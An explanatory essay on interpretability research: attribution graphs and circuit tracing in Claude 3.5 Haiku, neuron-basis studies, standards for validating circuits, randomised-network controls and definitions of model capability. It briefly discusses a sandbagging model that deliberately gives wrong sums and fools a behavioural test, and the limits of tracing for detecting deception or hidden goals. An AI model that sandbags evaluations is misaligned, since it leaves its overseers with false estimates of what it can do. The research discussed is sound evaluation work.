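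An attribution graph is a map of the corrected model's computation for one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs. The weight of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.6, the arrow's weight is 1.2. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can see how much came from each source.

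Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers group those with similar meanings by hand. Nobody can interpret the corrections, so parts of the computation stay unexplained. The graph also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

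### Recalling a state capital

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have produced the same answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin memorised from similar sentences.

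The graph contained two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They finalised the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital. The researchers relied most on these changes in output, because their interventions guaranteed some of the predicted effects of features on one another.

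In another experiment, the researchers took "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. When the researchers inserted features for places that were not US states, they sometimes needed a much stronger intervention to change the answer.

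Arora and colleagues later repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B using single neurons. They found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer "Austin" and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Because they selected the neurons by hand and knew the earlier result, some of the resemblance may come from their choices. The steering results are better evidence. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels, but steering the "state" group did not.

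The researchers also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, changing that neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This extends the finding beyond the Dallas prompt, though only to questions of the same form.

### Adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the example in which the model misdescribed its own method. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, using features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

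The last-digit feature for "6 + 9" also appeared in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a reference to an academic journal, the model had to predict the year volume 36 came out. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", whose sum ends in 8, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. An arithmetic test would not have revealed that the model uses part of the same circuit to complete a reference. How the model recognises that a reference calls for addition remains unknown.

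The researchers checked whether the model might have used a different method, such as the carrying it described, in the conversation where they asked it to explain its answer. They found the same addition features as before. They think its explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to give the right answers.

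### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, so the cases in their paper are not a representative sample of the model's behaviour. Even for these cases, they write, their account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

When researchers don't find a mechanism, it can be hard to tell why. The model was asked to write rhyming couplets, and in about half of the poems investigated, the researchers found features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", before the model had begun the line. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In the poems where they found no such features, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may not have had a feature for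 the word.

When tracing succeeds, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes, and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two. Validation takes longer, and training the transcoder beforehand takes substantial resources.

### The return to neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers can mostly interpret neurons directly, in which case they would not need to train a second network or correct for its errors. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate unit, or "pole". In early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and between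 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to combine unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

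Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, but the descriptions also helped to simulate how strongly neurons would respond to each token. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

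Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published a month after Cammarata's essay. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They interpreted the outputs with a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words.

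Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a model. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because facts were still spread across neurons. Most of the neurons they had to change, however, represented concepts related to that fact.

These findings are also useful for steering. A neuron pushes the model's running sum along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that these built-in directions steer models about as well as trained directions do.

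However, a circuit made of interpretable neurons is not necessarily small. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures are for predicting text in general, and a single narrow behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, as the agreement circuit does. But Arora and colleagues report that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

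Single neurons may also be the wrong units in some parts of a model or some kinds of model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running sum that passes between layers, even if the neurons don't have it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, patterns across many neurons gave better explanations than individual neurons. That result may not apply to current language models, since Cammarata found that later design changes made the neurons of image networks much easier to interpret.

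### What a successful trace supports

A successful trace supports a specific causal claim, such as that "Texas" features helped to produce "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, and that replacing them with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. The Dallas case shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step, but not how often it does so or how often it gets such questions right. Researchers need a larger set of questions to measure those rates. Even a convincing trace can also be incomplete or wrong.

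The method provides even weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent. Lindsey and colleagues think it could sometimes reveal deception or a hidden goal. But they warn that it would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing should reduce concern about a dangerous model only slightly.

The largest gap in circuit tracing is in explaining agents that work for hours. An attribution graph explains one token, and graphs grow as the prompt gets longer. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens, a researcher who spends ten minutes on each graph would need more than 8,000 hours to read them all, so researchers would have to guess which few tokens matter.

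Each graph also treats all the earlier text as fixed input. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 400 because of a note it wrote at step 12. A trace of the deletion might show that the note influenced it, but not why the agent wrote the note. Explaining that takes a second trace, at step 12. Between the two steps, the agent has also run commands and read their results, so part of the chain of causes lies outside the model and can't be traced through its activations. To find out whether the note mattered, researchers can run a behavioural test in which they delete the note and run the agent again from step 13, several times if its behaviour varies.

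## When an account of a circuit is correct

When researchers describe a circuit, they claim that certain components produce a behaviour and that each does a particular job. Either claim can be wrong even when an experiment seems to support it. The circuit may leave out components that matter, or a quite different circuit may fit the same results.

### Standards for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) set several standards that researchers now use. It examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The answer should be "Anna", the name that appears only once. In the proposed circuit, some heads detect the repeated name and others reduce the attention it gets, so that "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

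In the full model, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the wrong name. When the researchers ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the difference was about 3.10. The circuit's faithfulness, meaning the share of the original difference that it preserved, was therefore 87%.

The researchers also wanted the circuit to be complete, which means that it should respond to damage as the full model does. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. For every set of components *K* within the circuit, the gap

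|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. A large gap suggests that the model has other components that can do the work of *K*, and that the circuit omits them. A third standard, minimality, requires every component to make a difference, at least once certain others are gone.

The gaps were small when the researchers chose *K* at random or removed all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score, so even this carefully studied circuit was incomplete.

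Barez and colleagues propose a broader set of standards, which also apply to other mechanistic methods.

| Standard | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Compare the scores with the results of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Count the prompts on which changing them has a clear effect |
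| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with paraphrased prompts and other settings |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablate them, ablate everything else, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the account help people? | Compare people's predictions of the model with and without it |

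In this scheme, a circuit's sufficiency equals its faithfulness, and its necessity is the share of the score that the model loses without it. Specificity is the effect of ablating the circuit on the target behaviour, as a share of the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If ablating a circuit lowers the target score by 3.0 and the scores on two unrelated tasks by 1.0 each, its specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 1.0 + 1.0), or 60%. According to Barez and colleagues, real circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

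They also recommend running each test on random components, because such percentages mean little without a comparison. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the contributions of the model's heads added up exactly to the total effect, but only because of how the researchers calculated them. When the researchers kept the heads they had named and ablated the rest, the model did no better than with an equally large random set of heads, or with none. After they added 12 heads, for a total of 79, the circuit preserved about 60% of the effect.

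*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An experiment should be able to prove the claim wrong, the claim should hold for other kinds of input, and researchers should be able to use it to say in advance how the model will behave.

One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron drives this choice. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, and every man is a doctor, no experiment on those sentences can show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias, but a neuron that represents "male" is no evidence of bias. To find out which it represents, researchers need sentences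 about women who are doctors and men who are not.

Lee and colleagues judged that sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps and models built around named concepts each failed to meet at least one of their three standards, but they did not assess circuit analysis.

### When either of two components is enough

Redundancy can make a simple ablation test give the wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, works through a minimal case. The input is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 1, ablation has these results:

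| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who removes one at a time sees no change and wrongly concludes that neither matters. Removing both reveals the mistake, but testing every pair soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and the roughly 460,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form more than 100 billion. Some behaviours may also have three or more sufficient components, in which case removing any two would still show no change.

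Testing a proposed circuit for faithfulness doesn't identify the correct account here, because component A, component B, and the two together all get a perfect score by always giving the right output. Choosing the smallest circuit then rules out the correct account, which includes both components, and leaves a tie between the other two.

Patching can distinguish the three accounts. When the input is 0, the researcher sets A to 1, its value for the other input, and the output changes to 1. The account that includes only B wrongly predicts that the output will stay at 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the account that includes only A in the same way. But patching can miss components that ablation would find. If the output were 1 only when A and B were both 1, setting just one of them to 1 would change nothing, while removing either would break the behaviour, so researchers need both kinds of intervention.

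GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation. Some heads already counteract the main ones in the intact model, and ablating the main heads weakens this opposition, which looks like compensation. On either explanation, the fall in logit difference understates how much the ablated heads normally contribute.

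### Rival accounts of the same behaviour

In very small networks, researchers can count all the accounts that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and checked every possible circuit. One function was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR perfectly, and so did many different circuits within it. Even for a single circuit, they could assign logical roles to the neurons in several ways. Two different algorithms for XOR also matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention.

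Researchers can check whether different methods lead to the same circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the type of ablation and the score, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement of its size and most important layers, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

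Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers, and the next most common was that it is in the late ones. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, the rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but one published circuit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. The study covers only one small model and one task, so the rates may differ for other models and tasks.

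### Findings in untrained networks

Some methods find a mechanism even where none exists. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Maps of the most influential parts of an input can still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights. Probes recover information from random networks, and sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features from them. Circuit searches and attempts to match a network to an algorithm have also produced explanations of random networks. One reason is that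 a random network still passes on information about its input, which a probe can pick up.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *k* of *B* copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that a score this good would be unlikely if training had made no difference. If four of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, *p* is 5/101, or just under 5%. The test requires no further training, and 20 copies can be enough to get *p* below 5%.

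The researchers applied this test to probes on BERT, a language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already present in the words themselves, so a successful probe does not show that the model computed it.

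A circuit can pass this test and still be one of many that fit. The paper gives two reasons. With probes and features, the data may be too limited to separate rival explanations, as in the example of the doctors. Researchers can then restrict the explanations they allow, for instance by using simpler probes. With circuits, the model may really have several causes that are each enough to produce the behaviour, so researchers need more varied interventions. If several accounts still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them, with a measure of uncertainty.

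### A check against a known mechanism

Researchers can also test a method on a behaviour they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method of Ameisen and colleagues to sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had partly explained this behaviour in 2023, when they found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

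Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and traced the sentence about 1711. The results only partly matched the earlier study. Several of the most influential features favoured larger numbers, and one also responded to a later date written in Roman numerals. But one leading feature promoted year endings above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another responded only when the starting year ended in 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of five, and had no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

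The differences may arise because Goodfire chose the features using a single sentence. Goodfire suggests that averaging over many sentences might remove irrelevant features. The transcoder may also divide up the computation differently from the model, or the earlier account may be incomplete. Goodfire reported no interventions on these features, so the comparison shows that the method finds relevant features but not that they cause the model's answer.

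### Why an internal account needs behaviour

Researchers check circuits on narrow sets of prompts, and some claims need much broader evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make this case against research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument has five steps:

1. People want to predict and steer models and to know when to trust them. One strategy is to look for internal states that work as beliefs or intentions do in people.
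2. A state counts as a belief because of what it does. It should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, appear across many subjects and guide behaviour.
3. Other states can meet the same conditions. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Belief and acceptance come apart only when the situation changes, because acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief depends on the evidence.
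4. Probes and similar tools, as researchers now use them, do not vary the situation enough to separate such states.
5. Researchers therefore need to observe behaviour in many different situations, and should use what they find to decide what to look for inside the model.

Friedman and Duede borrow this approach from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that the field had come to focus too much on neural circuits and too little on behaviour. They wrote that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight.

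Their more detailed example is about electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce small, local ones. They then applied local signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

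In another paper from 2017, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because each does a simple job that isn't specific to any game. Researchers can therefore use ablation to show that a component is necessary for only one of the behaviours they tested, and still be wrong about what it does.

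The fourth step is the weakest part of Friedman and Duede's argument. Researchers could use probes and interventions in more varied situations, and Friedman and Duede leave open whether the problem is permanent. The argument also has less force against narrower claims. Researchers can show that "Texas" features help Claude 3.5 Haiku name Austin without deciding whether the model believes anything. Behaviour also cannot settle every question by itself, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth doing, but they want behaviour to come first.

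### Whether a short account can exist

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubts that researchers will ever find an explanation of an advanced model that a person can grasp. According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), such a model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a description more than a billion times smaller than the model could capture what it does, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

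A short explanation also has to leave things out, and Hendrycks expects it to lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks lie. In one of the essay's examples, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they slightly changed the task's format, the components they had found worked less well. Hendrycks compares models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule, and recommends studying and steering patterns across many neurons instead of tracing circuits. Barez and colleagues also count steering as mechanistic, so they and Hendrycks disagree mainly about circuits.

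The argument from size is strong against a complete account of a model, but weaker against a circuit, which explains only one behaviour. About 200 neurons reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form, though the rest of the model may still be necessary. Partial accounts can also be useful. Lee and colleagues cite a system that assesses arthritis from knee X-rays by first estimating medical concepts and then using them to make a prediction. When doctors corrected these estimates, the predictions improved significantly. In another case, researchers improved the code a model wrote by adjusting features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

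Neither example involved tracing a full circuit, and the X-ray system was designed to use concepts that doctors could correct. The objection about rare cases is also harder to answer. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers identified a feature in chat conversations that was linked to refusing harmful requests. The feature did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Researchers who use a partial account to correct a model therefore also have to test the correction on unusual inputs.

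## What it means for a model to have a capability

Test scores and circuits can both be evidence that a model can do a task, but how good the evidence is depends on what "can do" means. The phrase leaves open how often the model has to succeed, how much help it may have, and whether it matters how it gets its answers.

### Reliable success that is not a coincidence

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt a definition from philosophical work on human abilities. They start from the view, which they think most researchers hold, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions. By "model" they mean the architecture and weights, and they count the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and any filter on the output as background conditions. If a filter blocks all of a model's hate speech, users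 of the product will never see any, but the model still has the capability to produce it.

The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that picks tokens at random could produce any correct answer once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task among a model's capabilities only if the probability of success reaches some threshold δ. The right threshold depends on the purpose. METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, while Harding and Sharadin point out that even one situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern. Like a single success, a single failure proves little, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions.

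Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Someone could correctly sort Ming vases from forgeries by setting aside the battered ones, if the forgeries happened to be the battered ones. BERT did something similar on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that simple rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, largely explained its high scores. Its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

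Harding and Sharadin add a condition to deal with such cases. On their account, a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the relevant questions, it succeeds if it tries. With a threshold δ for "reliably", this becomes

P(success | the model tries, conditions *B*) ≥ δ, for at least one permitted *B*

The definition separates capability from both performance and propensity. If only attempts can succeed, then under any given conditions

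P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

The left-hand side is performance, and P(try) is a propensity. Suppose a model attempts 95% of harmful requests and succeeds at 80% of those attempts, so its overall success rate is 76%. Safety training then cuts its attempts to 1% of those requests. If it still succeeds at 80% of its attempts, the overall rate falls to 0.8%, but the capability is unchanged. Harding and Sharadin think this is roughly what safety training does to most harmful capabilities. They also think that giving examples in the prompt works partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it does attempt the task.

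The second factor is hard to measure when attempts are rare. In this example, 1,000 requests after training would yield only about ten attempts. The account also has a problem if, after training, no prompt ever makes the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the account could be amended to require that some action the model has a realistic chance of taking would lead to success.

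### What "trying" can mean

Harding and Sharadin say that a language model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They do not assume that the model tries in the human sense, which it may not. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not.

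One test of whether a model is adding checks that its answer changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model that follows the instruction will answer 57, which happens to be the right sum. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the model will still answer 57, which shows that it wasn't adding. Suppose the instruction instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model again answers 57. Replacing "+" with "plus" will probably change its answer, although the sum is the same. The evaluator discards outputs that fail either check and calculates the success rate from the rest.

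A model can pass both parts of the test and still give wrong answers, because an attempt may fail. But it is not always clear what the model was attempting. Suppose its sums are always one too low. The answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so they count as failed attempts at addition under the test, but they are also successful attempts to calculate *x* + *y* − 1. Similarly, a model that sandbags by deliberately giving wrong sums could pass both parts, and an evaluator who relied on the test would conclude that it had tried to add and couldn't.

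Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers cannot always tell from behaviour which explanation is best, and may have to examine and alter the model's internal representations. They also note that the test doesn't suit some tasks. In translation, for example, any change to the input may change the correct output, which leaves the tester no irrelevant features to vary.

### Two ways to multiply

Suppose one model multiplies by looking up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and another uses long multiplication. Both answer every question with numbers of up to two digits correctly. Holding back some questions for the test would not distinguish them, because the table covers those too.

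Both models also pass the test for trying, because their answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin would accept that the first model can multiply in this range, since they say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. Success is a coincidence only if the method gives the wrong answer in some possible case. Neither model's method does so for numbers up to 99, so both have the capability to multiply two-digit numbers. They differ in a broader capability, multiplying whole numbers of any length.

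A slightly wider behavioural test reveals this difference without any need to examine either model's internals. When both are asked for 123 × 456, the second model answers 56,088, but the first has no entry to look up.

Examining a model's internals mainly helps to predict where its success will end. A model that multiplies three-digit numbers by looking up answers in a table of a million entries would pass a three-digit test but fail at four digits. A researcher who found the table and counted its entries could predict this failure, while a tester who saw only the outputs would have to ask a four-digit question to discover it. Finding long multiplication inside a different model would be a reason to expect success on longer numbers, but the researcher should still test it on them, because the model might run out of room after eight digits or mishandle a rare case of carrying.

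The method also determines how many answers a repair affects. Correcting one entry in the table corrects one answer, whereas correcting the carrying step in the algorithm affects every product that requires carrying.

Davies and Khakzar describe this kind of difference using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which distinguishes what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical or software medium it runs on. Up to 99, the two models compute the same thing with different algorithms.

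Behaviour can still rule out some algorithms. A multiplication table for *n*-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, or 10²⁰ for ten digits, far more than any current model could store. A model that correctly multiplies randomly chosen ten-digit numbers must be using a more compact method, though the score doesn't show which.

Models often mix recall and reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining a looked-up last digit with an estimate of the total. For a similar reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat recall and reasoning as the ends of a continuum in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They found systematic differences in internal activity between benchmarks nearer one end and those nearer the other, but they make no causal claims, so these differences cannot show how a model reached a particular answer.

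### A machine that looks up its side of a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up its replies in a table so large that no conversation of up to an hour could expose the machine. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which at least one side always replies sensibly. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

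The machine can respond sensibly to anything a person might type during the hour. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. If so, being able to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which must also depend on how a system produces its responses. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of this method would stop treating the games as evidence that Jones was clever.

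Block allows that Martians who behaved like people but processed information quite differently could still be intelligent. He rules out intelligence only for systems that process information in certain ways, such as by looking up whole conversations.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses a figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition.

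But the size of the table matters a great deal to anyone testing a real model, because a model that responds sensibly to a wide range of unforeseen remarks cannot have stored all those conversations. It might still combine a smaller store with a set of tricks, and Block suggests that such a hybrid could do as well as most people.

Other philosophers reject the conclusion itself. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in every way essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to know the language, whatever its internal mechanisms. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, makes it unintelligent.

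Block grants that the machine has the capacity to respond sensibly and denies only that it is intelligent. Both sides can therefore agree about what the machine can do while disagreeing about whether words such as "intelligent", "reasons" and "understands" apply to it. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg objects that AI researchers routinely use benchmark scores to support claims that use such words. Konigsberg argues that better benchmarks would not solve the problem, because they would still score outputs, while the claims are about the process that produces them.

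Definitions of artificial general intelligence often take the opposite approach. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which criticises the approach, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rank systems by how well and how generally they perform, and treat the mechanism as secondary. There is a good case for this when the question is what a system can do, because a system affects the world through its outputs. A correct design for a weapon is equally dangerous whether the system worked it out or looked it up. On this view, only the range of situations in which a system succeeds matters, but the mechanism can still be evidence of whether it would succeed in situations nobody has tested, as with the multiplication table.

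### Knowledge that a model does not express

Unlike Block's machine, language models may not express everything they have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing.

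They measured knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and scoring both:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Gekhman and colleagues tried three ways of measuring a model's external knowledge, all of which scored answers using only the model's output probabilities. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that has the same name as a BMW engine. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, this question had two correct and four incorrect answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

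| How the answers were scored | Type | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | External | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | External | 2/8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | External | 5/8 |
| Probe on the activations | Internal | 8/8 |

Internal knowledge was higher than external knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms across all models and question types. For example, if the best external method ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

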